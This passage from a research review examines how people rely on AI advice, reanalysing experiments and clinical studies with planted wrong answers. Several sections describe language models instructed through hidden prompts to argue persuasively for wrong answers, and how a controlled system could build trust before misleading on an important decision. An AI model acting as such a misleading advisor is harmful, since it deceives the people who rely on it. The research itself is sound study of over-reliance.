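They also need an initial answer for every decision, which two of the three experiments they reanalysed had not recorded. For these, they modelled the initial answers on what people choose without advice. We cannot know from such a model what a particular participant would have said. If 60% of unaided people choose the AI's answer to a question, a participant who ignores the advice still has a 60% chance of matching it. If the modelled initial answer differs from the AI's, the match looks like reliance.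 This can make people seem to follow the AI more than they do, and can make reliance loss appear as discrimination loss.

Even if estimated perfectly, the benchmark would describe someone who knows more than most participants. The person in the example would have to learn what the flag means from only 11 flagged disagreements, so falling short of the benchmark is not necessarily irrational. The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it does not cover numerical estimates, where people often choose a number between the two.

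### When the AI is too good to complement

One of the reanalysed experiments comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fakes. Each group had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The AI, a simple statistical classifier, was right about 87% of the time on the 320 reviews used in the experiment.

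| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and the AI's accuracy | 74.6% |

Every group that saw a verdict did better than people alone but much worse than the AI. Guo and colleagues found that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own score, so there was hardly any complementarity to achieve. A small gap is expected if people's errors and the AI's are independent. People would then be right in about half of the 13% of cases that the AI gets wrong, so someone who always knew whom to believe would be right about 94% of the time. But people whose own answers are no better than a coin toss have little chance of knowing whom to believe.

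Dividing by an available gain this small makes the losses unstable. The best group was about 12 points below the AI, so its total loss would be 7 if the benchmark were 2 points above the AI, and 13 if it were 1 point above.

Guo and colleagues also compared people who saw the AI's accuracy with people who saw highlighted words. Reliance losses were similar, but discrimination loss was smaller for those who saw the accuracy. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when to believe the AI. This is hard to accept, because the figure was the same for every review. The highlighting may instead have made wrong verdicts more convincing. People who saw it agreed with the AI in 78.7% of cases. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they followed about 79% of its right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. Even highlighting random words raised agreement to 73.4%, significantly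 higher than with the verdict alone.

### When the person and the AI are about equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used AIs that were more accurate than both people alone and people assisted by the AI. To make complementarity more likely, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

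One task used 20 four-option logic questions like those on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A language model fine-tuned on such questions got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. About 100 crowd workers per group answered the questions, either unaided or with the AI's choice and its confidence shown beside the question. Some groups also saw an argument for the AI's choice, arguments for its top two choices, or one argument with a second added only when the AI was unsure. One of the researchers wrote the arguments with the help of a test-preparation book. Participants earned 30 cents for each right answer and bonuses for high scores.

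People who saw the AI's choice and confidence did about 20% better than unaided people, in relative terms, and outperformed the AI. Every group shown arguments also outperformed both, but the arguments produced no detectable further gain. An argument for the AI's choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people accept the AI's answers whether or not the answers were right.

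The reanalysis confirms the complementarity but shows that people missed most of the possible gain. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of questions. People followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, which is over-reliance under the decision-theoretic definition, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, and the arguments did not significantly reduce either kind.

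People can over-rely on AI and lose little, because the extra cases are often close calls. A rational decision-maker accepts the AI's answer first where its advantage is largest and stops where the advantage disappears. Someone who relies slightly too much also accepts the AI's answer in cases where their own is only a little more likely to be right. In the 100-case example, following the AI in three flagged disagreements on top of the 30 unflagged ones would lose only 1.4 points.

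Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations for this task should help people recognize the AI's mistakes instead of adjusting their general trust in it. The advice is sensible, but the size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Because the experiment had a concurrent design, they had to model the initial answers. Both this modeling and the upper-bound benchmark tend to inflate discrimination loss, and the lower bound corrects only for the benchmark.

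### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers

In Fogliato's re-arrest experiment, people gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction for each offender. Guo and colleagues score both with the same formula:

score = 1 − (answer − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the offender was re-arrested and 0 if not, and a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Probability answers scored much higher, so Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at the probability task. But the formula favours probabilities. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A yes-or-no answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so participants who were right about 57.5% of the time averaged about 0.575. So the difference could arise even if people used the same judgment in both tasks.

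Comparisons within each task are fairer. With the tool's advice, people gave probabilities that scored higher than those of people working alone, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. Advice can therefore improve people's estimates of a risk without improving the decisions they base on them, and an experiment that records only the decisions would not detect the improvement.

The reanalysis also addresses whether people should answer before seeing the advice. Guo and colleagues report that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. But in their appendix, which uses the lower-bound method, they appear to report the opposite for reliance loss. Answering first may affect the losses, but this experiment is weak evidence for an effect in either direction.

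### Following more without choosing better

Researchers can detect a change in reliance without calculating either loss. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw a written explanation, with or without the separate assessments of the photographs and specifications. The rates below are calculated from the reported outcomes.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
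|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The group with both additions was 5 points more accurate than the verdict-only group, which had neither. It followed more of the right advice but also more of the wrong advice, and the gap between the two rates was about 12 points in both groups. Most of the improvement would have occurred if the verdict-only group had followed as much advice as the group with both additions, picking the extra cases at random. Its accuracy would then have risen to about 65.3%.

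Relying more on the AI helped because it was more accurate than the participants. They would all have done even better by following it every time. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same displays could have lowered their accuracy.

Participants had little chance to use the separate assessments well, because the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Even so, when they agreed, displaying them reduced people's rejection rate for wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. The study shows that agreement persuades people even when it is unrelated to accuracy. It cannot show whether people would learn to treat disagreement as a warning if it did predict errors, especially as participants never found out which of their answers were right.

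### When the person and the AI have the same evidence

As with numerical estimates, a person and an AI gain less from each other if they base their answers on the same information. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, where the person and the AI each have some pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If a doctor and an AI notice the same shadow on a scan, the AI's opinion adds less than it seems to. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

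In the model, each party's evidence has a strength τ, and a party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strength of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%. Someone who neglects overlap adds the AI's evidence to their own after multiplying it by a trust weight. With a trust weight of 1, the person with AI beats both parties alone when

(2λ − 1) τ(person) < τ(AI) < [(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ] τ(person)

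If the lower limit is zero or negative, even a weak AI helps. The limits below are for a person who is right 76% of the time without AI advice.

| Overlap | AI accuracy at which the person with AI does best |
|---|---|
| 30% | up to 86% |
| 50% | up to 82% |
| 90% | 74% to 77% |

Above the upper limit, the AI alone does better than the person with AI, because the person gives too much weight to their own evidence. Below the lower limit, advice makes the person less accurate. At 90% overlap, for example, an AI that is right 65% of the time lowers the person's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.1%. Trusting the AI less would reduce this harm but would also lower the upper limit. In the model, high overlap leaves less to gain from combining the evidence, but a rational person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than either party alone.

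Kong and colleagues applied the model to 2,199 ChatBench answers from people who had answered first. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. People using Llama-3.1-8b were right 79.5% of the time, which is not detectably different from the 78.7% for Llama alone. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But they measured that evidence by how often the AI answered each question correctly over many attempts, and participants never saw those rates. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore reflect participants not knowing which questions the AI was good at.

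Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that used the person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the question to pick the answer more likely to be correct in each disagreement. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the participants, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. The researchers attribute this to people's ability to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. Following the AI more often would have helped with GPT-4o, the stronger model, but people's judgment of individual answers mattered more with Llama.

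The model links trust to Guo's reliance loss and awareness of overlap to discrimination loss. ChatBench is a weak test of the second link, because Kong and colleagues estimate the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the trust level they found, the model predicts that the overlap would have to exceed about 86% for double-counting to leave people worse off than working alone.

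## Experiments that plant wrong AI advice

An accurate AI gives too little wrong advice for experimenters to measure how people respond to it. A participant who makes 28 decisions with an AI that is right 95% of the time will see an average of 1.4 wrong recommendations. If she would have been right in half of those cases alone, she has an average of 0.7 chances to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Many participants would have no such chance, so experimenters could not calculate their RSR.

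A good AI tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where people often start with the same wrong answer as the AI, so these cases reveal little about reliance. Because these cases are harder, people would also do worse on them than on cases where the AI is right, even if they ignored its advice.

Planted errors help with both problems. Experimenters can insert wrong recommendations into seven randomly chosen cases out of the 28, so that right and wrong advice fall on equally hard cases. But participants then see a much worse AI than they would in practice, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenters design the experiment.

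### How plausible the wrong answer is

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in AI advice on seven reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

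In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered the questions alone. Another 238 could consult the language model GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

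People opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

The 79.8% overstates the influence of the wrong advice, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. People didn't record initial answers, so we can't count how many, but we can estimate it from the group without a chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, although people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions where it was planted. If the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 of every 100 questions where they opened it (14.3/0.528). In most of the other cases where they followed the advice, they would probably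 have been wrong without it.

Fewer people would follow the wrong advice if its error were less tempting, but those who did would be more likely to have changed their answer because of the AI.

### Track record and feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how an advisor's earlier mistakes affect reliance on its later advice. In all four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

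In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed a language model, GPT-4.5, to advise participants by arguing for an assigned answer. Depending on the participant's group, that answer was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The advisor agreed with the participant's initial answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, so the share of participants it persuaded is a switch rate.

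In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% switched if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but got no feedback. The switch rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the advisor's record made practically no difference.

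In these experiments, the advisor was right on the fifth question for about half the participants, so switching was not always a mistake. In the third experiment, the last question for each of the 420 students was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned feedback, and they gave some students a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

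| Advisor's first four answers | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the previously helpful advisor far more than the unhelpful one (67% against 21%). Trusting the advisor with the better record was sensible, but it led to more mistakes here because both advisors were now wrong. An experimenter who plants an error after a run of confirmed right answers will therefore measure much more over-reliance than one who plants it after a run of exposed errors. Without feedback, people followed the advisor that had been wrong every time at a rate of 48%, against 38% for the helpful one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

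Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The loss is clear, but the third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust. When the advisor had always been right, feedback raised the switch rate in conversations from 38% to 67%, a rise unlikely to be due to chance with groups of about 50. Part of the rise may have occurred because students also learned from the feedback that some of their own confident answers had been wrong.

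When participants get feedback, the effect of wrong advice also depends on when it comes. In the first experiment, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The second experiment gave no feedback and showed no such trend.

Participants noticed more about the advisors' accuracy than their task answers suggest, so a questionnaire would have missed most of their reliance on the advice. Students in the second experiment reported that the always-right advisor had made fewer mistakes than the others, yet they followed all three equally. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong advisor rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its last answer.

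In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

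Pay and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice either. Each participant answered one question without the chatbot. On that question, accuracy was 64.2% in the group with pay and feedback and 42.4% in the control group. With wrong advice available, it was 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice thus lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the first group and about 12 in the control group. The unaided figures are too rough to show that pay and feedback increased the loss, but they do not suggest a decrease. Pay and feedback made people better at the questions, which probably explains many of the extra rejections.

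### How persuasive the advice is

In the third Jones experiment, 42% of students across all conditions gave up their right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare hint. Results from scripted one-line recommendations may therefore understate how often a chatbot's mistakes would mislead people.

In the fourth experiment, 263 people made decisions with feedback and an advisor, which was either GPT-5, a newer model, or another participant. People ended up choosing the advisor's assigned answer in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of those with human advisors, including conversations in which the two had agreed from the start. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, 90% switched to the model's answer if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant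 difference. The human advisors had to defend an assigned answer to a question they might not understand, so the comparison is weak evidence about human experts.

People's knowledge of the subject also matters. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments to test whether the models were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Arguing for the truth made a difference of about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their initial answer, and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Experimenters who plant errors in questions that people are unsure about should therefore expect people to accept right and wrong arguments about equally often.

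Planting an error through a language model can also fail. GPT-4.5 sometimes dropped its assigned wrong answer and conceded that the participant was right. It did this most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, in 54% of conversations. When a model conceded to someone who had disagreed with it, it persuaded only 8% of people, compared with 71% otherwise. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Experimenters have to check the transcripts, because participants can look careful when the model argued badly for the wrong answer.

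### Deception and debriefing

Planted errors require some deception, and what participants know about it can affect their answers. Jones and colleagues said in the consent form that some deception was necessary, and warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct. People who had read this may have been more suspicious than ordinary chatbot users, which would make the measured reliance too low. But participants earned nothing for accuracy, so they had little reason to check the advice, which could have made the measured reliance too high. The experiments didn't measure the size of either effect.

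After the last conversation, the researchers revealed that the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for preset answers, some of them wrong, and gave participants the right answers to all the questions. Without this step, 44% of the students in the third experiment who talked with the model and got no feedback would have left with a wrong answer to a question they had first answered correctly. Few would have suspected deception on their own. In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong advisor thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

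Participants who learn in a debriefing that an AI advisor gave wrong advice on purpose may be wary of the advisor in their next experiment. Researchers who draw repeatedly on the same pool of participants should therefore ask about earlier studies.

### Making people think before they see the advice

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether an interface can protect people from wrong advice by making them think first. Such "cognitive forcing" can mean withholding information or asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, the early evidence showed that cognitive forcing reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions.

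However, *AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who score low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with low scores were also easier to mislead in the experiments of Jones and colleagues and of Shaw and Nave, so cognitive forcing may help least those who are more easily misled.

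Every participant in the Jones experiments gave an answer and a confidence rating before talking to the advisor. Even so, about 89% of those who were unsure and got no feedback switched answers. No group skipped the initial answer, so the experiments cannot show whether committing to one helped.

### A stress test for wrong advice

A forcing method that made people reject all advice would pass any test that used only wrong advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a "stress test" that tries to avoid this. Its first part compares accuracy before and after advice on the cases in which the AI is wrong:

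change on misled cases = final accuracy − initial accuracy

Liu calculated this from two existing datasets in which people made 24 judgments each, five of them with wrong advice. The dermatology participants averaged 15.5 years of experience in the field, while those who judged art were not experts.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Initial accuracy on misled cases | 51.2% | 51.0% |
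| Final accuracy on misled cases | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| RAIR | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| RSR | 66.6% | 85.1% |

The dermatology group lost less because it switched answers less often than the art group, not because it was better at spotting mistakes. RAIR and RSR add up to slightly less than 100% in both groups, which is no better than switching at random. The dermatology group abandoned 15% of its right answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected only 10% of its wrong answers when the AI was right.

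Initial accuracy matters because the planted errors may fall on cases of differing difficulty. In a third dataset, on trip planning, final accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% between conditions. Initial accuracy varied in much the same way, and the wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, so the range in final accuracy doesn't show that some conditions left people much more open to bad advice.

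A person who refuses all advice shows no change in accuracy and so appears perfectly resilient. Liu found this problem in the art data, where people who lost less accuracy on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases with right advice (a correlation of −0.61). Liu therefore recommends always reporting accuracy with right advice as well.

The second part of the test measures how people cope when a good AI gets worse. It divides performance in each period after the drop by performance before the drop, caps each ratio at 1, and averages the ratios. Liu applied this to an experiment where participants chose chess moves over 30 trials. For one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20.

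| Trials | Good final moves | Share of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21–25 | 20.8% | 30% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% | 47% |

The average of 30% and 47% gives a score of about 0.385. People recovered somewhat as they saw more bad advice. But of the 48 participants whose baseline was high enough for the calculation, only 8.3% returned to at least 90% of their baseline in the last five trials.

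Unlike the first measure, this score mixes the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, because its baseline includes the benefit of the good AI. Suppose someone makes good moves 40% of the time alone and 70% with the good AI. If she ignores the AI as soon as it gets worse, she returns to 40% and scores 0.57, although the bad advice has done her no harm. To separate the two effects, an experimenter also has to compare performance after the AI gets worse with performance without AI.

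### From planted errors to expected harm

The main objection to planted errors is that they are far too common. An AI that is wrong half the time can show how easily wrong advice misleads people, but it cannot directly show how much harm a real AI would do. For an estimate of that, the experimenter can weight the results by the real error rate e:

expected change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain with right advice − e × loss with wrong advice

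In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone had an accuracy of 45.8%. The chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. The table applies these figures to three error rates.

| AI's error rate | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6 points | 7.2 points | 51.2% |
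| 10% | 22.7 points | 1.4 points | 67.1% |
| 2% | 24.7 points | 0.3 points | 70.2% |

People did better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. At these rates of gain and loss, access would lower accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 64% of the time. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, people would lose far more by not using it, since they would get 67% right on their own and the AI alone would get 90% right.

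The same method can estimate the overall effect of wrong advice in the dermatology study. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and its wrong advice lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points in those cases, it would cause about four extra mistakes per 1,000 judgments. If those mistakes were missed cancers, they could still matter more than many small improvements, so the gains and losses may need to be weighted by severity as well as frequency.

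Reweighting assumes that people would respond to each error in the same way if errors were rarer. The Jones experiments suggest that they would not, at least with feedback, because people were much more likely to accept the AI's next mistake when it had a good record. But the loss per error has a limit, since wrong advice can only hurt accuracy on questions people would otherwise have got right. In Shaw and Nave's task that limit is 45.8 points, so the mistakes of an AI with a 10% error rate could lower overall accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

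It also assumes that planted errors fall on cases like those a real AI gets wrong. If real errors fall on harder cases, the ceiling is lower. For example, if people would get only 20% of those cases right on their own, the same AI could lower their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Experimenters can test the first assumption by giving different groups different error rates, but low rates require more participants. To collect 300 decisions with wrong advice, they need 60 participants if each sees five errors, and 300 if each sees one.

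If someone sets up an AI to mislead people, there is no natural error rate to use as a weight, because whoever controls the system can choose when it gives wrong advice. They can have it give good advice until a decision that matters. In the third Jones experiment, the students who got feedback and talked with an advisor that had always been right faced this sequence, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

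## Wrong AI advice in clinical diagnosis

Most participants in the experiments with planted errors were students or online workers. Doctors might catch more of an AI's mistakes because they have medical knowledge and daily practice in diagnosis. Researchers have tested this by showing doctors wrong AI advice on patients' scans and case histories, in settings where the doctors' answers did not affect anyone's care.

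### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The system suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating mammograms. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the average share of mammograms that each group rated correctly, with the standard deviation between radiologists.

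| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% (SD 11.7) | 19.8% (SD 14.0) | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (SD 10.1) | 24.8% (SD 11.6) | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% (SD 4.2) | 45.5% (SD 9.1) | 36.8 points |

Dratsch and colleagues call the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems "automation bias". When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced readers followed it significantly more than either of the other two groups did.

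The experiment did not measure how well the radiologists did without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, so these percentages do not show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. Suppose the inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Right suggestions then raised their accuracy by 30 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, right suggestions raised their accuracy by only 5 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 55. Either way, the two effects add up to 60 points, so the last column measures the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions. This holds only if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

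A doctor can also choose the wrong category and still make the right decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents, therefore sorts the categories into three groups that call for different management: 1–2 (benign), 3 (intermediate) and 4–5 (malignant). An answer is correct if it falls in the right group, so rating a category 1 mammogram as a 2 is not an error. Dratsch and colleagues scored the exact category, so some of the mistakes they counted may have made little difference to what a doctor would do next.

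In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that these planted errors, too, were far more common than the mistakes made by systems in clinical use.

### Diagnoses before and after the advice

The earlier *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) asked 302 participants from 41 countries to diagnose skin lesions from images, before and after seeing the output of an image-recognition model. More than half of the participants were board-certified dermatologists. They chose from seven diagnoses each time. The model was right about 80% of the time on a standard test set.

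When participants saw the model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 13.3 points (95% interval 11.5 to 15.2). Their accuracy did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant or a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

The researchers then created a faulty version of the AI. Where the model had favoured the right diagnosis, they switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Among 155 participants, the ordinary predictions raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, and the faulty ones lowered it by a median of 6.3 points.

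It is hard to say whether a real model's mistakes would do more or less damage than randomly chosen ones. A random wrong diagnosis may be implausible, so it may be easier to reject than a natural mistake. But the switch also made the AI look confident in its wrong answer, and participants changed their minds more often when the AI gave its own diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. A real model may be less confident when it is wrong. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The skin lesion experiment suggests that doctors would use these probabilities, but the probabilities would help only if they were lower when the AI was wrong.

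Doctors might also follow wrong advice regardless of who gives it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. An experiment that compares wrong AI advice with no advice therefore does not show that an AI misleads doctors more than a mistaken colleague would.

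An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. Ten readers are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, experiments that count only how often doctors accept a wrong recommendation would miss this kind of harm.

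### Biased predictions and image explanations

If doctors could see why an AI made a prediction, they might notice when its reasons were bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with a systematically biased model, which errs consistently rather than at random.

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to the medical magazine The Hospitalist. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI as a baseline and six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

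Predictions from the standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while predictions from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant. The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased predictions.

The baseline came from cases without AI, so the harm can be measured separately from the benefit, which was not possible in the mammogram experiment. The results do not show that explanations in general are useless. An image-based explanation can show which part of a scan influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out whether that part should have mattered. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine, her university's medical centre, that better tools were needed to explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

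### Explanations from language models

A language model can give its reasons in words, which a doctor can check against what she knows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a model's diagnosis. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans per case, and typed the diagnosis rather than choosing it from a list.

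A control group of 24 people worked without a language model. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 people), a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23). The researchers planted no errors and kept all the model's own mistakes. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current models err.

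In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or the first one if the model listed several. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

| Format | Model right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Gain over control, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
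| List of five | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table does not support this for the comparison with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 25–31% without it. Part of the advantage instead comes from better advice. The model got one more of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

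The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right (P = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis only and 95.8% with the list. Given such high accuracy, the model was probably right in most of them, so they provide little evidence about how people handle its mistakes.

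The list of five stands out more, because radiologists gave the model's first diagnosis in 63–80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five listed diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

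Another possibility is that the three formats gave wrong advice on different cases. In at least three cases, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong but the model's step-by-step answer was right. If those cases had a tempting wrong answer, many radiologists might have given it even without advice. The agreement rates can't rule this out because nobody recorded the radiologists' initial answers. Showing the same wrong diagnosis for the same case in all three formats would remove this difference.

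*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recorded physicians' initial answers. At a Chinese hospital, 28 physicians each diagnosed five cases from admission records, first on their own, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers called the model's output "biased" if its list did not include the right diagnosis, so here too the errors were the model's own, and "biased" has a different meaning than in Jabbour's experiment.

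The odds that a physician's answer would fail to improve were 46 times as high with a biased list as with a list that contained the right diagnosis (95% interval 6 to 5,868). After physicians had read the reasoning, the odds ratio was 54, with an equally uninformative interval. Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output often misleads physicians and that showing the reasoning does not help.

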